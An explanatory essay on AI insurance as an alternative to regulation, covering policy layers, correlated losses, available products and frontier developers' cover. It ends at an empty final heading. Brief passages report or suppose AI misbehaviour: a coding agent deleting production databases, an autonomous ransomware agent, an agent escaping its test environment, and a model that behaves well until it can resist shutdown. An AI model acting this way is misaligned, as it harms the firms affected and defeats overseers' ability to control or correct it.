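# Insuring AI systems instead of regulating them: private cover and government backstops for catastrophic AI losses

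## What it means to insure an AI system, and how insurance can do the work of rules

AI insurance covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause, such as a wrong answer that costs a customer money or a break-in by an automated agent. Insurers have begun to sell it to businesses. Some economists, lawyers and insurers want to require the companies that build AI systems to insure those systems, so that the price and terms of the insurance would push the companies to take care where a government would otherwise write rules. Because private insurers cannot carry the largest losses, most versions of the proposal add a fund that the AI industry pays into and a backstop, which is a government's promise, made before any loss, to pay some or all of the losses above a set amount.

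Suppose that 5,000 employers screen job applicants with software that runs on the same AI model, and an update causes the model to mark down older people. Thousands of applicants lose a fair chance at a job before anyone notices. They sue, and each employer spends $400,000 on settlements and lawyers, $2 billion in all. Insurers worry about events like this. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

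The employers pay the $2 billion first, because they turned the applicants down. They can try to recover the money from the model's developer, but CSIS found that developers' standard contracts typically cap what they owe a business customer at twelve months of fees. If each employer paid $20,000 in fees over the year, the developer owes them at most $100 million in total, a twentieth of the loss. The employers' own insurers may pay some of the rest, unless their policies exclude AI. The applicants might also sue the developer directly, and a large enough award would exceed the developer's insurance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its registration statement for a planned share sale that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.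 Any loss that nobody can pay stays with the people harmed or falls on taxpayers.

### What a policy pays, and where it stops

An insurance policy is a contract in which one side pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the other promises to pay for defined losses up to a maximum, the limit. The policyholder usually bears the first part of any loss, called the retention (or, in household policies, the deductible or excess). A large company rarely finds one insurer willing to supply the whole limit, so its broker combines several, each covering a layer of loss between two dollar amounts. A layer from *a* to *b* pays nothing on a loss smaller than *a*, *L* − *a* on a loss *L* between the two amounts, and *b* − *a* on any larger loss.

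Suppose a court holds the developer of the hiring model liable. The developer pays the first $20 million of any loss, one insurer covers the layer from $20 million to $100 million, and a group of insurers covers the next layer, up to $300 million. That upper limit is realistic, since CSIS cites press reports that OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks.

| Slice of the loss | Who pays | If the loss is $200 million | If the loss is $2 billion |
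|---|---|---|---|
| First $20 million | Developer (retention) | $20 million | $20 million |
| $20 million to $100 million | First insurer | $80 million | $80 million |
| $100 million to $300 million | Group of insurers | $100 million | $200 million |
| Above $300 million | Developer, as far as its money goes | nothing | $1.7 billion |

A developer that does not have the $1.7 billion is judgment-proof, meaning that a court can award the damages but nobody can collect them, so the threat of damages does little to deter it. Insurers also buy insurance, which is called reinsurance. The first insurer in the table might keep $30 million of its $80 million as its own retention and pay another company to carry the other $50 million. A government backstop would form one more layer, above the private ones.

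Policies also differ in whose losses they cover. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to other people. Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million after an AI-written summary in Google's search results falsely stated that the state attorney general was suing the firm. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) suggests that Google might have turned to its insurer for such damages, which would mean claiming on a liability policy. First-party cover pays the policyholder's own losses. Wolf River would have needed this kind of policy to insure against its lost sales, which it puts at $24 million for 2024. Some products combine the two. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell small American businesses a policy for AI agents that covers both misdirected transactions and claims by outsiders, according to National Law Review's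 *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* explains that a performance guarantee refunds licence fees or covers related costs if a model falls short of a benchmark, such as a rate of accuracy. The trigger, the event that makes the cover pay, is a measurement rather than a lawsuit or an accident, which leaves less to argue about in court. But the guarantee offers little protection against rare disasters, since a model can meet its accuracy target all year and still do great harm on one day.

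### Insuring the user and insuring the maker

The employers in the hiring case are deployers, businesses that use an AI system in their own work or products. Both deployers and the company that trained the model can buy insurance. Insuring the technology means insuring the AI model or system itself, usually through a policy its developer buys. The proposals mainly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

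*Insuring AI* (Lior, 2022), an early and detailed legal argument for using insurance to govern AI, frames the question as a choice between a first-party policy that the user buys and a third-party (liability) policy that the AI company buys. In practice, a deployer often needs liability cover too, as the employers do against claims from their applicants. The more important difference is what each buyer can do about the fault. An employer can switch products, have a person check the rankings, or stop using the software, but it cannot retrain the model or hold back the update. An insurer that raises the employer's premium is therefore putting pressure on a buyer that cannot correct the fault itself.

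Some of that pressure might travel upstream, if employers demanded a safer model or better contract terms. CSIS reports that even large deployers have little leverage, because only a handful of companies sell frontier models, and the twelve-month cap on fees shields the developer from most of its customers' losses anyway. An insurer that covers the developer deals with the party that can withhold or repair the update, and one repair serves all 5,000 employers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, makes a similar argument from fire insurance: a homeowner who builds in brick protects the neighbours too but gets nothing for it, whereas a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from every house that does not burn. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, a start-up in the AI insurance business, but did the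 research before joining.)

Insuring the deployer also has merit, because the same model may draft advertisements at one firm and rank job applicants at another. The developer's insurer may know a good deal about the model but almost nothing about either use. Lior stresses that the setting in which a firm uses AI affects how well an insurer can manage the risk. The article proposes adapting existing kinds of insurance rather than creating a special AI policy. It would use strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was careless, to encourage firms to buy this insurance. Lior expects AI accidents to resemble car crashes or workplace injuries more than nuclear bombs or terrorist attacks, and expects governments to step in when losses exceed some cap.

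That article appeared in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, and one of its recurring examples is a security robot that ran over a toddler at a Californian shopping centre. The comparison with car crashes suits the robot, but it suits a shared hiring model much less well because the model's losses have one cause and arrive together. An insurer can then no longer count on many good cases to offset a few bad ones.

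### How an insurer changes what its customers do

Insurance on its own can make behaviour worse through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. A developer with full cover, for example, has less reason to delay a release for another month of tests. The worry dates back to at least the nineteenth century, when, as Lior recounts, insurance was considered a violation of public policy.

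Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them from the rest. Suppose half of all developers are careful and cause average losses of $1 million a year, while the other half are careless and cause $5 million. An insurer that cannot distinguish them must charge each about $3 million to break even. Many careful developers will find that too expensive and leave, which pushes the premium toward $5 million. The economists George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed such markets in the 1970s, and CSIS sees the same problem in AI, where insurers have no independent way to check how their customers use the technology.

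Both problems give an insurer a motive to supervise its policyholders, because every accident they avoid saves it a payout. But cover can also make policyholders careless, and Lior admits that the evidence so far on whether supervision outweighs this carelessness is discouraging. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls the outcome a net regulatory effect if supervision outweighs carelessness and a net hazard effect if it does not.

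An insurer's supervision differs from a rule in its timing and in who must know what. A rule that prescribes precautions requires officials to identify them early. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on Californian AI policy, points out that this is hard in a young field. Liability law avoids that difficulty by waiting until someone has suffered harm. An insurer must price the harm beforehand, but it can revise its terms at each renewal. It can influence a customer through price, conditions, inspection combined with advice, and refusal to insure.

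Insurance can influence a developer's conduct through price. If a developer runs a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $300 million insured loss, the average loss is $3 million a year, and the premium has to cover at least that. A set of tests that halves the chance lets the insurer cut the premium by $1.5 million, so the developer gains by running the tests if they cost less than that. This assumes that the insurer knows the tests took place and has reason to think they work. Otherwise, it can still charge by company size or scale of deployment. Trout argues that even such a crude premium restrains a dangerous activity, because the premium grows with the activity, though it doesn't reward care. Insurers can also adjust the premium later based on a customer's claims record, which is called experience rating. Lior adds that a price steers conduct only when it depends on something the customer controls.

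The conditions of cover can be more specific. A home insurer may insist on locks for the doors and windows, and cyber insurers now insist on multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, now want evidence from AI companies, including testing protocols, audit trails and procedures for escalating problems, according to Mondaq's *Insuring AI*. A customer that breaks a condition may have its claim denied. The terms can also include retentions and limits, which leave some of the customer's own money at stake, and exclusions for deliberate or reckless harm.

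Policy conditions have little effect unless somebody checks that customers meet them. An insurer can audit a customer, monitor its systems, or have specialists attack an AI model to find its faults, which is known as red-teaming. Trout notes that red-teaming is cheap on a live AI system and was never available for nuclear plants. Insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a model is to err, which *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, likens to an audit of the technology. Because an insurer handles claims from many firms, it can also warn one customer about what went wrong at another. The customer can ignore this advice, so it is a weaker tool than the premium, but Lior thinks it is valuable in a field where so few people have experience of losses.

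Refusing cover is the bluntest of the four, and its force depends on who else demands proof of insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that cover for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted, according to CSIS. AI developers face no comparable requirement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal in a report carried by Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Nobody does, and they still release models. Deployers are more exposed to refusal, because business customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot show the relevant insurance. But under a blanket exclusion, no improvement a deployer makes will get it cover. CSIS calls this regulating by withdrawal, and contrasts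 it with offering cover on stated terms.

Fire insurance combined most of these methods. When electricity brought a new fire hazard into American buildings, insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, which dates from 1894, to research the danger, write standards and certify products. Trout, Dattani and Kvist present this history as a model for AI in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. An insurer can require certified equipment as a condition of cover instead of testing every lamp itself. Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. It and the International Code Council, another private body, draft the model fire and building codes that most American states and towns adopt. The codes are binding only once a government passes them into law. Insurers then grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set their prices accordingly. According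 to CSIS, this is why governments almost always adopt the codes.

The parallel with AI is imperfect because a developer can alter a model after selling it, while a lamp stays much as it was when the laboratory tested it. A certificate for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next. Lior makes a similar point about compensation funds, arguing that makers' contributions should change over a product's life because software updates change AI products.

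### Three meanings of "alternative to regulation"

Writers who offer insurance as an alternative to regulation have at least three different arrangements in mind.

In the most sweeping version, insurance replaces rules about how to build AI. The law would make developers liable for the damage and perhaps require them to insure against it, but would let whoever has to pay choose the precautions. *foom liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong that builds on a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes that the most ambitious AI laboratories carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. It presents this as preferable to a pause or a ban on research into human-level AI.

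A different version keeps detailed standards but has private bodies write them and insurers enforce them, much as fire insurers did with electrical goods. Developers would comply because they couldn't get insurance unless they met the standard, and they would lose customers if they were uninsured. Trout and colleagues hold this view and have a commercial interest in it, since Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which develops such standards and audits.

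Insurance can also supplement public rules. Legislators would still decide who is liable for what and require developers to disclose their safeguards, while insurers would price the remaining risk and inspect the companies taking it. Trout argues for this approach in the 2026 article, citing the example of American nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and accredit operators alongside the public authorities.

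## Why the largest AI losses are hard to insure

These arrangements work only if some insurer is willing to sell the cover. An insurer can sell it if it can estimate the losses, charge enough to pay them and survive a bad year. Many AI losses pose no great problem. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software firm, in nine seconds, and the latest surviving copy was three months old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* An insurer could pay for hundreds of accidents like this every year if they happened to different firms for different reasons. It gets into trouble when a single loss is enormous or when hundreds of firms lose their data at once.

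### Berliner's nine criteria

According to CSIS, insurers have assessed new risks for four decades against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies them to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The paper was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. In the table, the first five criteria concern whether an insurer can calculate the risk, the next two whether buyers and sellers can agree on terms, and the last two whether society and the law will accept the cover.

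| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses happen by chance and follow some predictable pattern | Hard to judge unless somebody systematically validates what the system produces |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the worst case | Failures in health care or finance could threaten insurers' solvency |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Regulatory fines and large-scale misinformation could make it unusually high |
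| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to measure, across many similar policies | Little history and very varied uses, though claims should become frequent enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer does not know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how customers manage them |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and costs, and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps beyond the means of small firms |
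| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Cover for harmful or biased content may conflict with them |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear enough to write it | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

The Association gave each criterion a colour, and CSIS counts three reds (a violation of traditional insurability), five yellows and one green. Summarising the work, Jia and colleagues name maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. (CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss at one point, but its detailed discussion matches the Association's.) Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. They consider older AI, which classifies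 or predicts within a narrow task, relatively insurable.

Jia and colleagues assessed maximum loss without relying on any extreme scenario. They considered only risks to commercial enterprises and excluded harm to society at large, such as deepfakes in elections. They still concluded that faulty or malicious code from an AI system could disrupt services widely enough to cause systemic loss, in which many unrelated policyholders suffer losses at once from a shared cause.

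The verdict on average loss is less secure. CSIS illustrates it with a C$812 loss from a chatbot at Air Canada, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, the $110 million claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. CSIS treats these as one kind of failure, in which a system confidently generates false content. But criminals deceived Arup on purpose, and a copyright claim is about copying, not false content. An insurer that priced chatbot errors, fraud and copyright separately would face a narrower range of losses in each, but it would still have few claims to calculate an average from.

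Information asymmetry is easier to document. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at the Lloyd's marketplace in London, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. According to CSIS, most answers rested on opinion because insurers collect little data on AI use and often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who help to choose their companies' insurance, and those whose firms used generative AI most often or had suffered severe failures were the most interested in cover. Jia and colleagues take this as a possible sign of adverse selection, though it may only mean that such firms have more to lose.

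Under Berliner's framework, a risk is also easier to insure when there are many similar policies, and AI meets this criterion poorly. Medical diagnosis and bank lending have little in common, so an insurer learns little about one from claims in the other. But a hospital and a bank may run the same model, so their systems could fail at the same time.

### How pooling works, and when it stops working

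Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 in 100 chance every year of a $100,000 loss. The average loss is $1,000 per policy, so the insurer expects ten claims and $1 million of payouts a year. The standard deviation for a single policy, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is about $10,000, or ten times the average. Pooling the policies makes the total far more predictable, but only if the losses are mostly independent.

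Let *n* be the number of policies, *s* the standard deviation of the loss on each, and *r* the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means that the losses are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, of the average loss per policy is:

*s*²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) · *r* · *s*²

In the variance of the total loss, each of the *n* policies contributes *s*², and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of different policies contributes *r* · *s*². The average loss per policy is the total divided by *n*, so its variance is the total's variance divided by *n*². As the insurer sells more policies, the policies' own contribution, *s*²/*n*, shrinks towards zero, but the contribution from pairs approaches *r* · *s*².

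Working in thousands of dollars, with *s* = 10, the standard deviation of the average loss falls as follows.

| Number of policies | Independent losses (*r* = 0) | Slightly correlated losses (*r* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 2.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 2.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2.24 |

If losses are independent, the total payout on 1,000 policies typically differs from the expected $1 million by about $320,000, or three claims. With a correlation of 0.05, it typically differs by about $2.26 million, more than twice the expected payout, and selling a thousand times as many policies barely reduces this variation relative to the expected payout. However many policies the insurer sells, its average loss per policy is no more predictable than it would be with 20 independent policies.

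An insurer can face claims from all its policyholders at once even when the correlation between their losses is only 0.05. Suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that a shared fault hits all 1,000 policyholders, while separate accidents make up the rest of each policy's 1 in 100 annual chance of loss. The correlation is then almost exactly 0.05. The insurer pays about ten claims in an ordinary year, but 1,000 claims, totaling $100 million, in a year when the shared fault occurs.

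Such an insurer could easily believe its business was safe. The shared fault accounts for only about $50,000 of its $1 million average annual cost, and there is a 99.5% chance that ten years of claims would show no sign of it. The standard deviation is also misleading, because a $100 million loss lies about 44 standard deviations above the average and so looks nearly impossible. To survive that loss, the insurer needs capital or reinsurance worth roughly a hundred times its usual annual payout, and it must recover that cost from its customers.

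Reinsurance does not remove the problem. A reinsurer pools risks from many insurers, which helps when a storm hits one insurer's customers and misses another's. But if the insurers all cover users of the same model, the reinsurer has a larger share of the same risk. CSIS observes that the pool then amounts to one large insured party rather than a thousand small ones.

### Where the correlation comes from

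The most obvious source of correlated losses is the small number of companies that supply the models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers. Its co-authors include staff of AIUC, insurers, brokers and AI companies, several of which would profit from a larger AI insurance market, but the paper still names correlated losses as a serious obstacle to that market.

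Spreading policyholders across three providers makes the pool's losses more predictable than relying on one. Suppose the 1,000 policyholders are divided evenly among three models, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of failing for all its users, and that the models never fail for a common reason. By the formula, the standard deviation of the average loss drops from about 2.26 to 1.33. A single failure now costs $33 million, but one of the three will occur about once every 670 years. With three models, even an enormous pool would be only as steady as 60 independent policies.

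This calculation assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that different companies' models fail independently. Developers train their models to score well on the same public tests. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that this could make the models more alike, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* adds that current tests do not measure whether failures would hit many policyholders together. An insurer that spreads its customers across providers therefore cannot tell how much this reduces its risk.

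The usual remedy, spreading customers across countries and industries, helps even less. A property insurer with too many houses in Florida can look for customers in Japan, because the same hurricane will not hit both. Si (2026) explains in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry* that such diversification fails when organizations everywhere run functionally identical AI systems, which may share corrupted training data.

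Models also depend on other shared services. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* lists cloud computing and the software frameworks used to build AI agents as other things that could cause simultaneous losses. Two rival models that run in the same data centre can go down together. In November 2025 an outage involving one large technology provider caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion of losses, according to Insurance Business. Such a wide range for an event that had already happened suggests how hard it would be to estimate these losses in advance.

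Attackers can also cause correlated losses. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish without human direction. *Agentic AI and the law* (Artzt and deVadoss) recounts that the agent combined more than 600 actions and destroyed a company's database. It got in through a flaw that already had a fix and through login details that nobody had changed. Many other systems have the same weaknesses, and an attacker could run copies of the agent against thousands of them at little cost. The victims need not use AI themselves, so an insurer that counted only customers that use AI would miss them.

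Agents may also cause losses by reacting to one another. Trout and colleagues list such multi-agent failures among the scenarios that insurers need to model. Suppose thousands of companies use agents to buy supplies, and each agent orders early when prices rise. The orders push prices up, which prompts more orders, until some firms have overpaid badly and others cannot buy what they need. Every agent has done what its owner wanted, and no provider has shipped a faulty model. Using several providers would offer little protection, because the losses come from how the agents interact in one market.

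Accumulation risk is an insurer's total exposure to systemic loss across all the policies it has sold. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings, identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause accumulation across different lines of insurance. One event can lead to claims under several kinds of policy. In the hiring case, 5,000 employers would claim for discrimination suits, some might face shareholder suits over their directors' oversight of the software, and the developer might claim on its own liability policy. If three departments of one insurer wrote those policies, none would see the whole exposure.

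### Large losses with a ceiling

Martin Eling sorts AI losses by how insurable they are in a 2026 paper, *Understanding AI risk*. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses manageable, along with some liability claims and cyberattacks that use AI. He thinks it is much harder to insure failures that hit many organizations at once, losses where responsibility is unclear, and extreme scenarios with little history. Eling also co-wrote the Geneva Association's assessment, so its agreement with his paper is not independent confirmation.

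Courts or legislators can settle who is responsible for an AI loss, and insurers will gain experience as claims come in, but neither would prevent one fault from causing losses for thousands of customers.

Data on past AI incidents are also hard to interpret. Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on which of four databases he used. He cautions that the growth partly reflects wider use of AI and more thorough reporting, so an insurer cannot treat it as growth in the risk per customer. In one database, physical harm was more than twice as common in systems without human oversight as in fully supervised ones. Underwriters could therefore ask about oversight, though the difference may be partly because unsupervised systems do more dangerous work.

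Size alone does not make a loss uninsurable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an Aon executive told the Financial Times the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss. According to CSIS, a single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for established risks such as property and marine cargo. Many insurers each take a layer and balance it against unrelated business, since a bad year for one AI developer need not coincide with a bad year for shipping.

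AI developers can't yet buy cover on that scale, because insurers will not commit the money to a risk they understand so poorly. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Better information would help a great deal, because an insurer that could inspect a model, estimate how often it fails and set an upper limit on the damage could price a layer of cover and find others to share the rest. Trout and colleagues think businesses that use agents could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030, provided the industry shares data and standards. They also warn that the upper limit seems to be rising, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

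### Losses that arrive together

CSIS calls information asymmetry the most fundamental failure and argues that solving it would make every other problem easier. But solving it would help less with correlated losses. Suppose an insurer knew which model each of the 5,000 employers used to screen applicants. It would then know that a bad update could cost it $2 billion, but the loss would be just as large and would still arrive all at once. The insurer would mainly use this knowledge to limit how much of this business it takes.

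To do that, insurers can track which customers depend on which model, turn some of them away, cap what they will pay for all the claims from one event, or exclude the shared cause. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks that they cannot yet insure, such as losses from the failure of a model provider. These measures protect the insurer's solvency, and so its ability to pay other claims, such as those for fires and floods. But each employer in the hiring case would then have to pay its own $400,000.

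Charging more does not solve the problem quickly. In the earlier example, the fair price of covering the shared fault was $50,000 a year across the whole pool. Ignoring interest, an insurer that saved this amount every year would need 2,000 years to collect $100 million, and the fault might occur in the first year. Someone has to have the money before the loss or be able to borrow it afterwards. Governments can borrow on that scale, which is one reason CSIS compares systemic AI losses to terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents.

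The damage may also grow if insurers respond by withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. They expect a sudden withdrawal of cover to make the slowdown worse, as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aircraft. An individual insurer has no reason to count these wider losses when it decides to stop selling.

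Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about the insurability of AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that many existing liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and that cyber insurance grew from similarly small beginnings into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This is good evidence that insurers can learn to cover a new technology's everyday accidents, but weaker evidence that they can cover a shared failure. Insurers can collect premiums for years before a shared failure happens, and the one in the example would have looked successful in 1,999 years out of 2,000.

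### Losses that leave nobody to pay or to claim

An insurer cannot pay more than it has, so it can be judgment-proof, as a developer can. If a group of insurers can raise *K* dollars in total, they pay the smaller of the loss and *K*, and the premium reflects only that amount.

Suppose insurers would pay at most *K* = $50 billion, and a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The insurers' expected payout is $50 million a year, while the total expected damage is $10 billion a year. A precaution that halves the chance of the disaster is worth $5 billion a year to society but saves the insurers only $25 million, so they would cut the premium by no more than that. A precaution that instead reduces the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion is worth $9 billion a year to society, but the insurers would offer no discount for it because they would still pay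 the full $50 billion if the disaster happened.

More money would narrow this gap. Trout and colleagues propose special institutions for disasters such as an attack with biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of control over an AI system. These might include a government backstop and an insurer that the leading AI developers own together. If *K* rose to $500 billion in the example, the reward for halving the risk would rise to $250 million a year, which is still a twentieth of what the precaution is worth.

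Insurance could not compensate for a disaster that killed everyone, however much capital insurers held, because no one would be left to make a claim, award damages or pay them. The prospect of paying compensation therefore could not deter developers from risking such a disaster. An insurer that cared only about its payouts would charge nothing for the risk of extinction, so a developer could double that risk without raising its premium, as long as the risk of smaller accidents stayed the same.

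Insurance could still reduce the danger indirectly. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and damages another company's systems causes an ordinary, insurable loss. To avoid paying for it, an insurer may require the developer to restrict what its agents can reach, and the same restrictions might stop a far more dangerous system later. This works only when small accidents and catastrophic ones share a cause. A model that behaved well until it was capable enough to resist being shut down would produce no earlier claims, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand a precaution against it.

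## What cover for AI can be bought, and what insurers exclude

Insurers sell a few policies written for AI, and in late 2026 the largest pay up to $50 million per customer. Most companies rely on the liability and cyber policies they already hold. If such a policy pays for an AI loss only because its wording neither mentions nor excludes AI, the cover is called silent. Affirmative cover names AI losses and states what it will pay. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry comes from silent cover, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Insurers have spent much of 2026 securing the right to withdraw silent cover.

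### Policies written for AI

According to CSIS, the reinsurer Munich Re has since 2018 sold aiSure, a performance guarantee that pays if a model misses an agreed target. Suppose a lender's software checks 100,000 mortgage applications a year, and the policy pays $200 for each error above a 2% error rate. If the software gets 3% wrong, the lender receives $200,000 for the extra 1,000 errors. Munich Re insures an actual mortgage-screening tool, which it evaluated itself before offering cover. Its spokesman told the Journal that its limits for errors by AI models go up to $50 million.

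Armilla AI is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers carry the risk. Chaucer and Axis Capital, which operate in the Lloyd's market, back it. Its policies pay up to $25 million and cover invented or inaccurate answers, models that perform worse than they should, and breaches of regulations.

Testudo began selling its policy in January 2026 to medium and large businesses that use generative AI. The policy covers lawsuits against the customer on a claims-made basis, which means it must be in force when the claim is made. If an employer's software marks down older applicants in 2026 and they sue in 2027, the employer needs a policy that is in force in 2027. If its insurer drops AI cover at the 2027 renewal, the employer would have no cover for the lawsuit, even though it paid premiums throughout 2026.

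Testudo insures companies that use AI models. AIUC comes closer to insuring the technology itself, since its policyholders include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover and audits companies against its own standard, AIUC-1.

Larger insurers have mostly added AI to policies they already sell. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a liability policy for small businesses in March, according to *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral. One of HSB's examples is water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty guide to installing an appliance. QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they complied with the Act's governance rules. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy, from October 2024, covers companies that develop or run their own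 generative models, but not those that use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT. CSIS points out that this excludes the customers most likely to need the cover. AXA XL can question a company about a model it built, but a company that uses someone else's model knows little more about it than the insurer does.

The definitions in these policies can remove much of the advertised cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some policies cover a model only if the customer declared it in advance and used it for the declared purpose. In the hiring case, the developer updated the model, so an insurer might argue that the employers had declared only the earlier version. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems, whose workings the customer cannot explain. Hardly any business could explain why a large language model gave a particular answer,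 so an insurer that read the exclusion strictly could refuse most claims involving one.

A limit of $25 million or $50 million matters far more to a developer than to a typical deployer. In the hiring case, each of the 5,000 employers lost $400,000, which is far below these limits.

### What frontier developers have and what they need

OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, which Aon arranged, is up to $300 million, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times in October 2025. That is the most that any AI developer is publicly reported to have and six times what Munich Re or AIUC offers, but the lawsuits against OpenAI could cost billions. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said at the time that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that supply frontier models. A year later, insurers that specialize in AI told the Journal that the biggest developers' potential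 liabilities run into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these insurers have an interest in a high estimate.

The largest settlement so far is Anthropic's. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reports that the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest to authors who accused it of downloading millions of pirated books. The settlement pays about $3,000 per work, which implies roughly 500,000 works. Further suits are possible because the settlement releases only past claims and none about what Anthropic's models produce, according to the *Bartz et al v Anthropic PBC notice* sent to copyright owners.

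The settlement shows that an AI developer can owe far more than anyone will insure, but it is a poor guide to the cost of an AI accident because the authors sued over how the company had acquired its training data, and no model had malfunctioned. Liability insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a developer might struggle to insure such a loss even if insurers had plenty of capital.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which must tell investors about the company's business and risks, on October 26 as part of its application to sell shares to the public. According to National Law Review, the filing warns that Anthropic's existing insurance may not cover all the liability that could arise from outsiders misusing its models, from the models' own behaviour or from their use in high-risk settings. It calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving"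 and says that the company may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms or at all.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A company also has good reason to mention any risk that investors might later accuse it of hiding. In its warning about insurance, Anthropic admits that it sees a gap in its cover but does not estimate the gap's size.

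The richest developers can cover losses of a few billion dollars without insurance, but a $2 billion loss could bankrupt a smaller one. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, enough to pay its copyright settlement 87 times or the $2 billion hiring loss 65 times. Much of that money, however, will go toward the roughly $800 billion it had committed to spend on computing.

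Insurance gives even a rich developer an outsider's judgment of its technology, which cash does not. The Journal reports that insurers sell policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since even a small policy shows that an insurer examined the risk and accepted some of it. How thoroughly the insurer examines the risk depends on how much it could lose.

### Captives and contracts

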